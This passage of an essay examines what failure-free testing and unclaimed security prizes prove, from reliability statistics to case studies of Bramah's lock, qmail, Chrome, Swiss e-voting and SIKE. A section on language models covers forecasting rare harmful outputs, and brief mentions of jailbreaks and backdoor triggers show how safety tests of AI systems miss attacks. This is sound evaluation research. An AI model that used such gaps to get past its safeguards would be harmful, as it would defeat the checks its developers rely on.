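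An observer with a strong prior could manage with less testing, but then nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. To be satisfied after the test, an observer must already have given the system a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving the million hours, so the test added 4.2 percentage points.

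The developer's track record doesn't help much either. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92 per cent, which would be too low for an airliner.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the airliner requirement. A tester running one copy of a system that reliable should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years.

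They also examined reliability growth models, which use the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix bugs to predict how reliable a program will become. One program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six versions. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

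Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures before those that cause rare ones. The remaining bugs each show up very rarely, so every improvement takes longer than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

One solution is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance for nuclear power stations that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a station needs more protection, its designers have to add separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and a test of that size is feasible.

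### Why the limit does not bind an attacker

A cash machine might have a bug that makes it pay out without charging the account when a customer asks for £10, cancels twice and asks for £10 again. Ordinary customers do this about once in ten million transactions. If the bank tests the machine on three million transactions chosen at random from its records, it has only a 26 per cent chance of triggering the bug. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million.

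This conclusion is correct. But a thief who learns the sequence can make the machine fail every time he uses it.

Let D(x) be the probability that a user supplies input x. The failure rate is the sum of D(x) over all inputs that break the system, and random testing estimates this sum. An attacker can instead supply one bad input every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent. Random testing could rule out such an attack only by showing that no bad inputs exist, which would require testing every possible input.

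Even without attackers, a failure rate is specific to a particular group of users. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert test results between environments.

A tester could sample from attacks instead of ordinary use, for example by trying 3,000 past attacks on similar machines. If none works, she could use the rule of three to conclude that fewer than one attack in 1,000 will succeed, but only if past and future attacks are independent draws from the same distribution. The next attacker may know that those methods fail and try something else, which changes the distribution.

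### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson used a simple model to show how badly a defender can fare. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with a day job who wants to break into an army computer can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The army's tester has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, and can test for ten million hours a year.

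With a million bugs, somebody finds one every 1,000 hours on average. The attacker should therefore find about one in his first year, and has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. His success then depends on whether the army has found the same bug.

Anderson wrote that the army would find 100,000 bugs in a year and would have a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. His own assumptions give lower numbers. At one bug per 1,000 hours, ten million hours of testing a year would yield 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total. The chance that the army has found any particular bug is 1 − e^(−0.01), also about 1 per cent, and rises to 9.5 per cent after ten years. By the same arithmetic as for the airliner, a 95 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug would require 3 billion hours of testing, or 300 years.

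The slip strengthens Anderson's conclusion. The army does 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker, yet the attacker's bug is almost certainly still unfixed when he wants to use it.

He considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much testing to find one and has to recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with others, but his effort still costs far less than the army's programme. A single fix that removes thousands of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents a common memory error, would help the defender much more. So would making the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

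The model also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. In practice some are much easier, and both sides tend to find those first, so the attacker's bug is more likely to be one the army already knows about. How much this helps the army depends on how many obscure bugs remain once the easy ones are gone.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

Testers can learn more from failure-free tests if they look at more than whether the system failed. One example is fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. The individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

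Böhme proposed borrowing a method from ecologists, who have a similar problem. In a study he cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of rainforest. They identified 6,144 species but could not be sure how many they had missed.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good had worked out a way to estimate this while breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 beetles, and 30 of them are each the only one of their species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next beetle belongs to a new species is 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. This is because any of the 1,000 beetles was equally likely to be caught last, and the last beetle would have been a new species only if it was one of the 30.

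In fuzzing, an input corresponds to a beetle, and what the program does with it corresponds to the species. Each branch of code that an input reaches can count as a species, for example. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and reached 50 branches exactly once each, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If the fuzzer has seen no errors so far, an input that triggers one would also count as something new. *STADS* (2018), Böhme's longer account of the method, shows that the estimate is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers an error.

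For this purpose the rule of three gives a tighter limit, 3 in a million. The Good–Turing method is more useful for deciding whether further testing is worth the extra computing. If another 25 branches have come up exactly twice, Böhme's formulas give an estimate of about 50 undiscovered branches. Another million inputs should reveal about 32 of them, and the chance that the next input reveals a new branch would then fall to about 1 in 54,000.

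The method has two limits. Böhme notes that it covers only errors that the testing tool can recognise. A fuzzer might trigger an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers and not register an error. The estimate also applies only to inputs that this fuzzer is likely to generate, and a programmer can easily write a branch that runs only for one number in a trillion. Böhme replies that typical programs don't look like this, which is reasonable for accidental bugs but less reassuring if somebody planted the branch on purpose, or if an attacker can read the code and work out the number.

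Language models allow a different kind of extrapolation, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. If three million random prompts produced no harmful answer, by the rule of three there could still be up to a thousand harmful answers in every billion.

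A prompt's elicitation probability measures how close the prompt came to producing a harmful answer. It is the chance that the model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a prompt 9,999 times and comply once. A developer who samples one answer per prompt would almost certainly miss this, but can detect it by sampling many answers or, for a particular harmful sentence, by calculating the sentence's probability directly.

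Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log Q(n), in base 10, has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the developer's test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no harmful answers.

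To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten worst prompts in a small sample and compared the forecast with the results from a larger one. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

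These results help a developer predict what will happen when many more people send the same sorts of prompts. But the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecast therefore doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak.

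### What an unclaimed prize does to the odds

A contest deals with this problem by inviting people to search as an attacker would, so its result depends on how good the search was. Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much the quality of the search matters.

Suppose sponsors run contests on 1,000 similar systems, of which 900 have a qualifying flaw, so the prior probability of a flaw is 0.9. Assume the judges never accept a false report. If the detection probability is 0.2, entrants report flaws in 180 of the 900 flawed systems and miss them in 720. The prize goes unclaimed for those 720 and for the 100 sound systems, so 720 of the 820 systems with unclaimed prizes, or 88 per cent, are flawed.

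| Detection probability | Flawed systems with unclaimed prizes | Sound systems | Probability of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 720 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 100 | 0.08 |

A null result multiplies the odds that a flaw exists by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the contest would detect an existing flaw. The prior odds here are 9 to 1, so a null result from a contest with d = 0.9 lowers them to 0.9 to 1, which still leaves about a 47% chance that a flaw exists.

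The prior matters just as much. If almost every system of this type has a flaw, so that the prior is 0.999, the probability of a flaw is still 91 per cent after the excellent contest in the bottom row finds none. For a sponsor who starts with a prior of 0.5, the same result lowers the probability to 1 per cent. Two people who agree about how good a contest was can therefore still disagree sharply about whether the system is safe.

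Sponsors have to estimate the detection probability, and breaking it into steps helps. People have to hear about the contest and enter. At least one entrant needs the skill to find the flaw and the right access, such as the source code or enough attempts, and has to spend enough time looking. The rules have to cover the flaw, and the person who finds it has to be willing to report it.

If each of these six steps has a 90 per cent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did, the detection probability is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 26 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each step would need about a 99.8 per cent chance. So a sponsor can do well on every step and still run a contest that misses nearly half the flaws. Organisers can measure some of this directly by planting flaws and counting how many the entrants report.

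The detection probability also differs from flaw to flaw. A contest might be almost certain to catch a narrow jailbreak that thousands of people could find by chance, but unlikely to catch a backdoor whose trigger is a random string. The sponsor has to consider the probability of detecting the flaw that would do the damage.

### A hundred entrants with the same idea

Sponsors like to announce how many people took part. Suppose 100 people enter, and each has a 3 per cent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. If the probability of a flaw was 90 per cent before the contest, it would fall to 30 per cent if nobody found one.

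But the number of different approaches matters more than the number of people. All 100 entrants may have read the same blog posts and try the same tricks, in which case they all succeed or all fail. The detection probability is then close to 3 per cent, and a null result leaves the probability of a flaw at almost 90 per cent. If the entrants fall into ten groups, each with its own set of tricks, the detection probability is 26 per cent.

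Entrants can all miss the same flaw even if they never copy each other. Suppose each entrant has a 6 per cent chance of finding any flaw in the easier half, while finding one in the harder half takes an idea that no entrant has. The average chance per entrant is still 3 per cent. But the entrants will almost certainly find an easy flaw and never find a hard one, so the detection probability is about 50 per cent instead of 95 per cent.

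Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so a failure by one version is a sign that the others may fail too. Similarly, if 100 people have lost a contest, that is a sign that the next entrant may lose too.

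### Schneier's objections

Schneier (1998) described most of these difficulties, without the mathematics, in an essay in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on computer security. Companies at the time often offered large sums to anyone who could break their encryption or firewall, and advertised the product as secure when nobody did. Schneier gave three reasons to ignore such claims.

Schneier complained that the contests were usually unfair. Professional codebreakers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness they find as a result. Contests often hid the algorithm and accepted only a complete break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL published a scrambled message and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, but researchers who studied the algorithm itself broke it repeatedly,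 and Schneier says everyone agrees it was badly flawed. Of the six steps, the FEAL contest failed on access and scope.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls or records the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they might do 1,000 hours of different work, or they might all repeat the same 100 hours. They might also be incompetent. He wrote that an unclaimed prize "just means that no one won".

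He also thought the prizes too small. At 125 dollars an hour, which he called a conservative rate, a prize of 10,000 dollars pays for two weeks of an expert's time, 100,000 dollars for 20 weeks, and a million for about four years. But an entrant may find nothing, someone else may get there first, or the company may refuse to pay. If his chance of collecting is one in five, a prize of 100,000 dollars justifies only four weeks of work. Experts can earn more reliably by consulting, or can study a widely used system and publish what they find.

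Schneier illustrated a further problem with an example about his own house. He could offer 10,000 dollars to the first person to break in and steal a book from his shelf. Even if nobody claimed the money, a burglar might have got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

The flaws that finders keep to themselves are likely to be the serious ones. If a criminal will pay 300,000 dollars for a way into a bank and the bank's prize is 100,000, a dishonest finder will sell it to the criminal. He has no reason to hide a trivial flaw that nobody else would buy. Reports of many small flaws and no large ones could therefore mean that large ones are rare, or that finders are selling them elsewhere for more.

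Schneier approved of a public challenge to factor large numbers because researchers were interested in the problem anyway. He also offered a $10,000 prize for the best criticism of Twofish, an encryption algorithm he had helped design. He published the algorithm in full, and entrants could win without breaking it completely. But he thought the best measure of a system's security was how much expert analysis it had survived, with or without a contest.

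### Putting a price on a break

David Lie and M. Satyanarayanan reply to such criticisms in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, a 2007 USENIX security workshop paper. They agree that past contests were unfair and paid badly, but blame the way vendors ran them. They propose that an independent body run the contests, much as a testing laboratory certifies electrical goods.

A vendor would submit a product, a scenario describing what the attacker may do, a time period and a reward. The certifying body would first examine the product. If it found a flaw, it would keep the vendor's fee and cancel the contest. Otherwise it would open the product to public attack and pay the reward to the first person who succeeded. If nobody did, it would issue a certificate stating the scenario, period and reward, which would expire after a few years. Customers could then compare two password systems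 that had faced the same scenario by the size of the reward and the length of the contest.

The fee would be smaller than the reward, so the certifying body would bear part of the risk, like an insurer, and would have a reason to estimate it well. If the fee were 20 per cent of the reward, for example, the body would lose money on the public contests if attackers won more than one in five, even before it paid its own inspectors. But a vendor could cheat by planting a flaw, telling a friend about it and splitting the reward. Lie and Satyanarayanan would let vendors offer large rewards only after their products had built up a good record.

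The proposal addresses much of what Schneier objected to, since experts would screen the products and the rules and rewards would be better. It does less about finders who stay silent. Lie and Satyanarayanan argue that an attacker will report quickly because somebody else might claim the reward first. This works on a finder who wants the reward, but one with a better offer loses only the reward by waiting. If Anderson's model is right, whoever claims the reward will probably have found a different flaw.

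They also admit that nobody knows how to convert the size of a reward and the length of a contest into a measure of security. A product that survives ten months is probably not ten times as secure as one that survives one month, and a $1,000,000 reward may not attract ten times as many attackers as a $100,000 reward.

Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist who worked on this problem at Harvard in the early 2000s, proposed measuring a system's security in money, as its cost to break, and using a market to estimate that cost. A sponsor offers a reward for a flaw and raises it until somebody accepts. If nobody claims the reward at 70,000 dollars but someone does at 80,000, the cost of finding a flaw is probably somewhere near those figures. A finder could hold out for more, but would risk losing the reward to a competitor.

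Suppose an attempt costs c and has a probability s of producing a working attack, so that a break costs c/s on average. Someone who finds an attack has a probability a of being paid the reward R, so an attempt is worth making if s × a × R is greater than c. If capable people know about the offer and none of them thinks it worth trying, they must estimate that c/s is greater than a × R. With a reward of 100,000 dollars and an even chance of payment, the lower bound on the average cost of a break is 50,000 dollars by their estimate.

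This makes several of Schneier's objections easier to handle. A sponsor with a reputation for paying promptly raises a, and therefore the bound. A sponsor who hides the source code raises c, but only for attackers who don't have the code. There is no useful bound if few capable people have heard of the offer. There is also none for anyone who could sell the flaw elsewhere for more than the reward, since they would stay silent whatever it had cost them to find.

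Cost to break is especially useful where a flaw almost certainly exists. For a chatbot, the Bayesian probability of a flaw starts close to 1 and tends to stay there, but it still matters whether a jailbreak takes an afternoon or a year. Anthropic's bounties on its safeguards and the cost figures from the research organisation FAR.AI are both relevant to how hard a chatbot is to jailbreak.

A high cost is reassuring only if it exceeds what an attacker stands to gain. A lock that costs 50,000 dollars to break will protect a painting worth 10,000 from a thief who wants to make a profit. But an attacker who pays for one break in a piece of software can use it against every customer until the developer fixes it, or sell copies to others. And some attackers are not trying to make money, so a sponsor cannot find out how much they are prepared to spend by offering a price, however high.

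## Security prizes that went unclaimed for years

After someone breaks a system whose prize had long gone unclaimed, it is easier to see what stopped everyone else, and so which part of the detection probability was low. In at least one case, many capable people had looked for years without having the right idea.

### The lock in Bramah's window

Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, patented a new kind of lock in the 1780s. The one he displayed in his shop window had 18 sliders, and the key had to push each of them to exactly the right depth. According to the Linda Hall Library, a notice beside it promised 200 guineas to anyone who could "make an Instrument that will pick or Open this Lock". The offer is usually dated to about 1790, though the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* dates the surviving lock to 1801. On either date, the prize went unclaimed for at least half a century.

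The lock spent nearly all of that time sitting in a window rather than being tested. In *The spectacle of security*, the historian Churchill (2015) reports only one attempt before 1851, by a mechanic who tried for a week in 1817 and failed.

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent an American lockmaker at the Great Exhibition. He first opened a famous lock by Bramah's rival Chubb, in under half an hour by most accounts. He then opened the Bramah lock after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Arbitrators decided that he had not damaged it, and the firm paid him, although he had used several instruments and the notice referred to only one.

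So the chance of detecting a flaw had been low because almost nobody skilled had tried. The prize does not seem to have been too small, since 200 guineas was several years' pay for a labourer. Hobbs also had a commercial reason to try, because his employer sold a competing lock and his success was good advertising. A prize can also go unclaimed because the product is too unimportant to attack. Churchill found a poster from 1837 on which another lockmaker, Thomas Parsons, offered 1,000 guineas to anyone who picked his lock. Somebody, presumably Charles Chubb, wrote on it that trying was not worth anyone's while because people would not buy Parsons's locks anyway.

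Bramah's firm complained that only an experimenter could work as Hobbs had, alone with the lock for days and with an instrument kept fixed in the keyhole. The firm had a point, since a burglar would rarely get such a chance. But the contests also banned force, and a journalist of the time observed that burglars found it easy to open the best locks with a crowbar. The result was therefore a poor guide for a shopkeeper who wanted to know whether his shop was safe.

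### A guarantee with exclusions

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote the mail server qmail because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail server at the time. In March 1997 he promised 500 dollars to whoever first published a security hole in the current version of qmail that others could confirm. Anyone could download the program and read its code. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) wrote that nobody had found a hole, and he doubled the prize.

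The qmail guarantee excluded attacks that overload a server, the lack of encryption, and faults in the operating system or other software. At the hourly rate Schneier used to judge prizes, the original 500 dollars would have paid for four hours of an expert's time. But more than a million mail servers ran qmail by 2007, so anyone who found a flaw could expect fame, and a criminal could expect to gain much more.

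Two years earlier, in 2005, the security researcher Georgi Guninski had reported three errors in the way qmail handled very large amounts of data. The program stored the length of a piece of data as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed about 4.3 billion. If the length went higher, the number wrapped round to a small value, and qmail set aside too little memory. According to the security database of the FreeBSD operating system, Guninski claimed that one of the errors was exploitable on a machine with a lot of virtual memory. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole. He said that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the part of qmail that receives messages, so the lengths would always fit.

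Fifteen years later the security company Qualys examined qmail and came across the same errors. Its report, *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), explains that one of them also affected the part of the program that delivers messages to users' mailboxes. The packages that Qualys checked all limited the memory of the part that receives messages, as Bernstein had assumed, but none limited the memory of the part that delivers them. An attacker could send a huge message to a Debian computer with the standard settings and run commands as almost any user except the administrator.

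Bernstein replied that he ran every part of qmail under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. The next day, Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein had paid no bounty because he blamed the scripts that operating systems use to start qmail. Qualys added that the money would have belonged to Guninski anyway.

A capable person found the error within eight years and reported it publicly. But the man who had made the guarantee also decided which reports counted, and he did not accept this one as a flaw. He could defend his decision under the rules because he had openly stated the assumption about memory. A user who had installed the standard package with its default settings would probably have disagreed. Such disputes are common. Schneier (2001) describes another in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*. In 2000 a music industry group offered 10,000 dollars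 for stripping the copy protection from songs, and researchers claimed to have broken four of its methods, but the group admitted to only two.

The flaw also became more serious as computers gained memory, though the code stayed the same. Few computers in 1997 had room for a four-gigabyte message, but by 2020 a cheap laptop might have the 8 gigabytes of memory the attack needed. A failure to find flaws in the early years was therefore little evidence that the program would be safe on later machines.

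Still, qmail's guarantee had some basis. Bernstein, its author, counted 14 security holes announced in Sendmail in 1996 and 1997 alone. Anyone who chose qmail for its record got a safer program than Sendmail, even if it was not as safe as Bernstein believed.

### Three years unbroken, then three breaks in three days

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest whose entrants win money, and often the laptop they attack, by breaking into popular software. To beat a web browser, an entrant has to show that merely visiting a web page can give an attacker control of the computer. In 2009 entrants beat Safari, Internet Explorer and Firefox, but not Google's new browser, Chrome. Nobody beat Chrome in 2010 or 2011 either.

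Chrome handled web pages inside a sandbox, which limits the damage a program can do. An attacker therefore needed one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and usually another to escape it. Charlie Miller, who beat Safari in the 2009 contest, said afterwards that he also had a Chrome bug but did not know how to exploit it. The contest counted only complete attacks, so his bug did not appear in the results. In 2011 Google offered 20,000 dollars to anyone who beat Chrome, but the entrants who had signed up to try did not go through with it.

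In March 2012 the French company VUPEN hacked Chrome on the first day of Pwn2Own. At the same conference, Google was running a contest that paid $60,000 for a complete attack. Sergey Glazunov won one of these prizes, and two days later a teenager who called himself Pinkie Pie won another.

Nobody came forward when the prize was 20,000 dollars, but several people did when it was 60,000. This is roughly how Schechter's rising reward would work in practice, although attackers had also had another year to study the browser. The earlier unclaimed prizes had put a lower bound on the cost of a break, but not a very high one.

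VUPEN's case is less comfortable because it sold attacks to governments. In May 2011, two months after Chrome had survived its third contest, the company released a video of what it said was a working attack and kept the details for its customers. Google's engineers replied that the flaw was in Flash, a separate program that came with Chrome. In 2012 the head of VUPEN told *Forbes* that he would not share the company's method with Google even for a million dollars. Google withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own that year because the rules let winners keep part of their attack secret. For a finder like VUPEN, reporting a flaw was the unlikely step, and a prize three times as large did little to change that.

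### The Swiss ballot box

The most instructive case lasted only four weeks, during which two very different searches of the same system took place. Switzerland wanted to let more citizens vote over the internet, and Swiss Post, the national postal service, had a new system with two kinds of protection. Individual verifiability lets each voter check that the system has recorded her choice correctly. Universal verifiability lets auditors check mathematically that nobody has altered the recorded votes.

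The national government and the cantons required a public attack on any such system before its first use. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* says that an accredited body was already carrying out an intrusion test as part of certification, and that the public test would add many people. Anyone could register for the public test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019 and offered prizes of up to 50,000 francs for altering votes without detection. Swiss Post had published the system's source code on 7 February, as the law required.

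Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports both results:

| | Intrusion test | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Confirmed or accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part in the intrusion test of Swiss Post's voting system. None got into the system or changed a vote, and all 16 confirmed findings were in the lowest severity class. But people who read the code found three critical flaws. Swiss Post suspended the system and withheld it from the vote on 19 May.

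The first of these flaws became public on 12 March, about halfway through the test. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who were not taking part in it, had found that universal verifiability did not work. The system's servers shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can match them to voters. Each server then has to prove that the votes it puts out are the same as the votes it received. The proof relies on commitments, in which the server fixes a number without showing it and cannot change it later.

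In a simple version, the server commits to a number m by publishing gᵐ × hʳ, where r is random and g and h are public. This is safe as long as nobody knows how g and h are related. But if the server knows that h = g⁵, it can change m after publishing. For example, if it commits to m = 1 with r = 4, it publishes g²¹, because 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. It can later claim that it committed to m = 6 with r = 3, because 6 + 5 × 3 is also 21.

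Swiss Post's software did not make the servers prove that they had chosen the public numbers without learning such a relation. A dishonest server could have replaced votes and produced a proof that passed the auditors' checks. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* notes that the flaw did not help anyone break into the system. It mattered only if an attacker was already inside, and universal verifiability is meant to deal with that situation.

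This explains why 3,200 people could miss the flaw. They were attacking a running website from outside, where they couldn't see it, and even someone who suspected it would have had to take over a server before using it. Another 3,000 entrants of the same kind would hardly have helped. Detection was unlikely because entrants had only outside access and the rules concentrated on getting in. The people who found the flaw needed the code and a knowledge of cryptographic proofs, but did not need to attack anything.

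Another of the flaws concerned individual verifiability. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* says it also affected the system already in use, which four cantons had adopted from 2016. According to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*, Swiss Post said the error could not have altered an election unnoticed, because it would have produced invalid votes, which officials would notice when decrypting the ballots. Even if that is true, the flaw had gone unreported through about three years of real votes. The Chancellery ordered independent reviews and an assessment of its own certification procedures.

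The intrusion test had no plausible way to find the three critical flaws, which is better evidence that it was weak against them than the fact that it missed all three. The organisers had not planted the flaws to measure the test, and three is a very small sample. A test with an independent 63 per cent chance of catching each flaw would still miss all three about one time in 20. Entrants also had no reason to report the same flaw again once Lewis and her colleagues had published.

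In its answers to the public, the Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledged that certain attacks depend on mistakes by voters or officials that a public test cannot realistically imitate. It also accepted that someone who found a weakness might sell it to an attacker, but argued that this would not matter as long as the organisers also heard about it and fixed it. In Anderson's model, though, the organisers would probably hear about a different flaw from the one sold.

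Swiss Post has repeated the test on later versions. Swiss Post (2022) reported about 3,400 hackers and 60,000 attacks in four weeks, and nobody got in. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) lists four findings. Swiss Post confirmed one, a minor problem unrelated to security, and the finder received 4,500 francs. The top prize had risen to 250,000 francs by then, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*. For another of the yearly tests, Swiss Post's *Hacker test passed* gives about 8,800 attacks, 26 reports and no vulnerabilities.

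These figures are hard to compare because they count different things. Sixty thousand attacks by 3,400 people is about 18 each, and a program can send 18 requests in a second. The 2024 report is more useful because it includes the number of internet addresses that made more than 50 access attempts, which was only 146. That is probably closer to the number of serious entrants than any of the headline totals. The later null results are stronger evidence than the 2019 result alone, because the prizes are larger and, mainly, because experts have been able to study the code outside the test.

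### A code that fell to an old theorem

SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to resist future quantum computers, which could break most of the encryption that protects the internet today. It was based on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. The US standards agency NIST accepted SIKE into a long public competition for such schemes, in which cryptographers publish their full designs and try to break each other's.

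Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered 5,000 dollars for breaking a very small version of SIKE and 50,000 for breaking a somewhat larger one. Both versions were far weaker than anything meant for real use. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize within three months. The larger prize went unclaimed for a little over a year.

On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition. On 22 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven claimed the $50,000 prize with an attack that also broke the full scheme. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), their program solved the larger challenge in less than five minutes on a single processor core and broke the strongest version of SIKE in about 20 hours.

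Each SIKE user took a secret walk through an enormous network of mathematical curves and had to publish its endpoint, along with some extra information about the walk. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes how Decru, who had been trying to build on SIDH, began to suspect that his approach could attack it. He and Castryck came across a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani that let them use the extra information to retrace the walk. They then worked out the attack in a day or two.

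This case had most of what the others lacked. The design was public, experts had worked on it for 11 years, the rules accepted any attack, and researchers had good reason to publish. But the attack required knowledge from a remote part of mathematics. In an article that StatNano (2022) reposted, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz estimated that fewer than 50 people knew enough. Even they could miss it. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the more complicated objects used in the attack, told *Quanta* "shame on me" for not thinking of it.

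Schneier's alternative to contests was years of expert analysis. Dustin Moody, who helped lead NIST's competition, told Communications of the ACM that cryptography can offer nothing better. SIKE shows that such analysis can also fail. In this case it failed before anyone relied on the scheme, because NIST was still studying SIKE and had not chosen it as a standard.

### Why RSA-2048 is better evidence

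The best-known prizes that have never been claimed involve RSA, an encryption method from 1977. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. This is easy for 15, which is 3 times 5, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer for numbers with hundreds of digits.

In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with RSA, using a 129-digit number, and offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. One of RSA's inventors estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. It took 17 years, because mathematicians found better factoring methods and about 600 volunteers lent their computers. A company founded by the inventors later published a list of larger numbers to factor, including the 617-digit RSA-2048, which carried a $200,000 prize. The company withdrew the prizes in 2007,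 but people have continued to factor the smaller numbers without them. Nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048.

Researchers have factored the smaller numbers up to 768 bits in 2009 and 829 bits in 2020, the latter using about 2,700 years of processor time. The standard formula for the best known method implies that RSA-2048 would need about 200 billion times as much work as the 829-bit number. This record provides far more evidence than an unclaimed prize alone, because it shows that skilled people tried hard and how much they could do.

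Long study of one mathematical problem has other advantages over a short contest on a product. The problem never changes, so work from 1990 still applies, whereas a new version of Chrome can contain flaws that no earlier entrant could have found. Researchers publish partial progress and dead ends, so others can build on their work and are less likely to repeat failed attempts. Anyone can also check a claimed solution by multiplying the two factors and seeing whether the result is RSA-2048, which leaves no room for dispute over whether the flaw was in the product or the operating system.

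SIKE was broken despite having these advantages, since it was also a well-defined problem with a series of test sizes. Based on the cost of the old methods that Castryck and Decru (2023) give in their slides for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, breaking the smallest full version of SIKE should have taken about 20 quadrillion times as much work as breaking the 50,000-dollar challenge. Their new attack broke the challenge in under five minutes and the full version in under an hour. Extrapolating from small cases is reliable only as long as nobody finds a different kind of method.

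Someone could also unexpectedly find a fast way to factor large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor published a fast method that needs a large quantum computer, which is why NIST wanted replacements for RSA. A surprise on ordinary computers is less likely than it was for SIKE, because many more people have studied factoring for much longer, and their steady improvements suggest that they understand the problem fairly well. A lack of progress can mean that a problem is hard or that nobody has tried the right approach. Attacks on SIKE went from essentially no progress in 11 or 12 years to a total break, according to the cryptographer Christopher Peikert.

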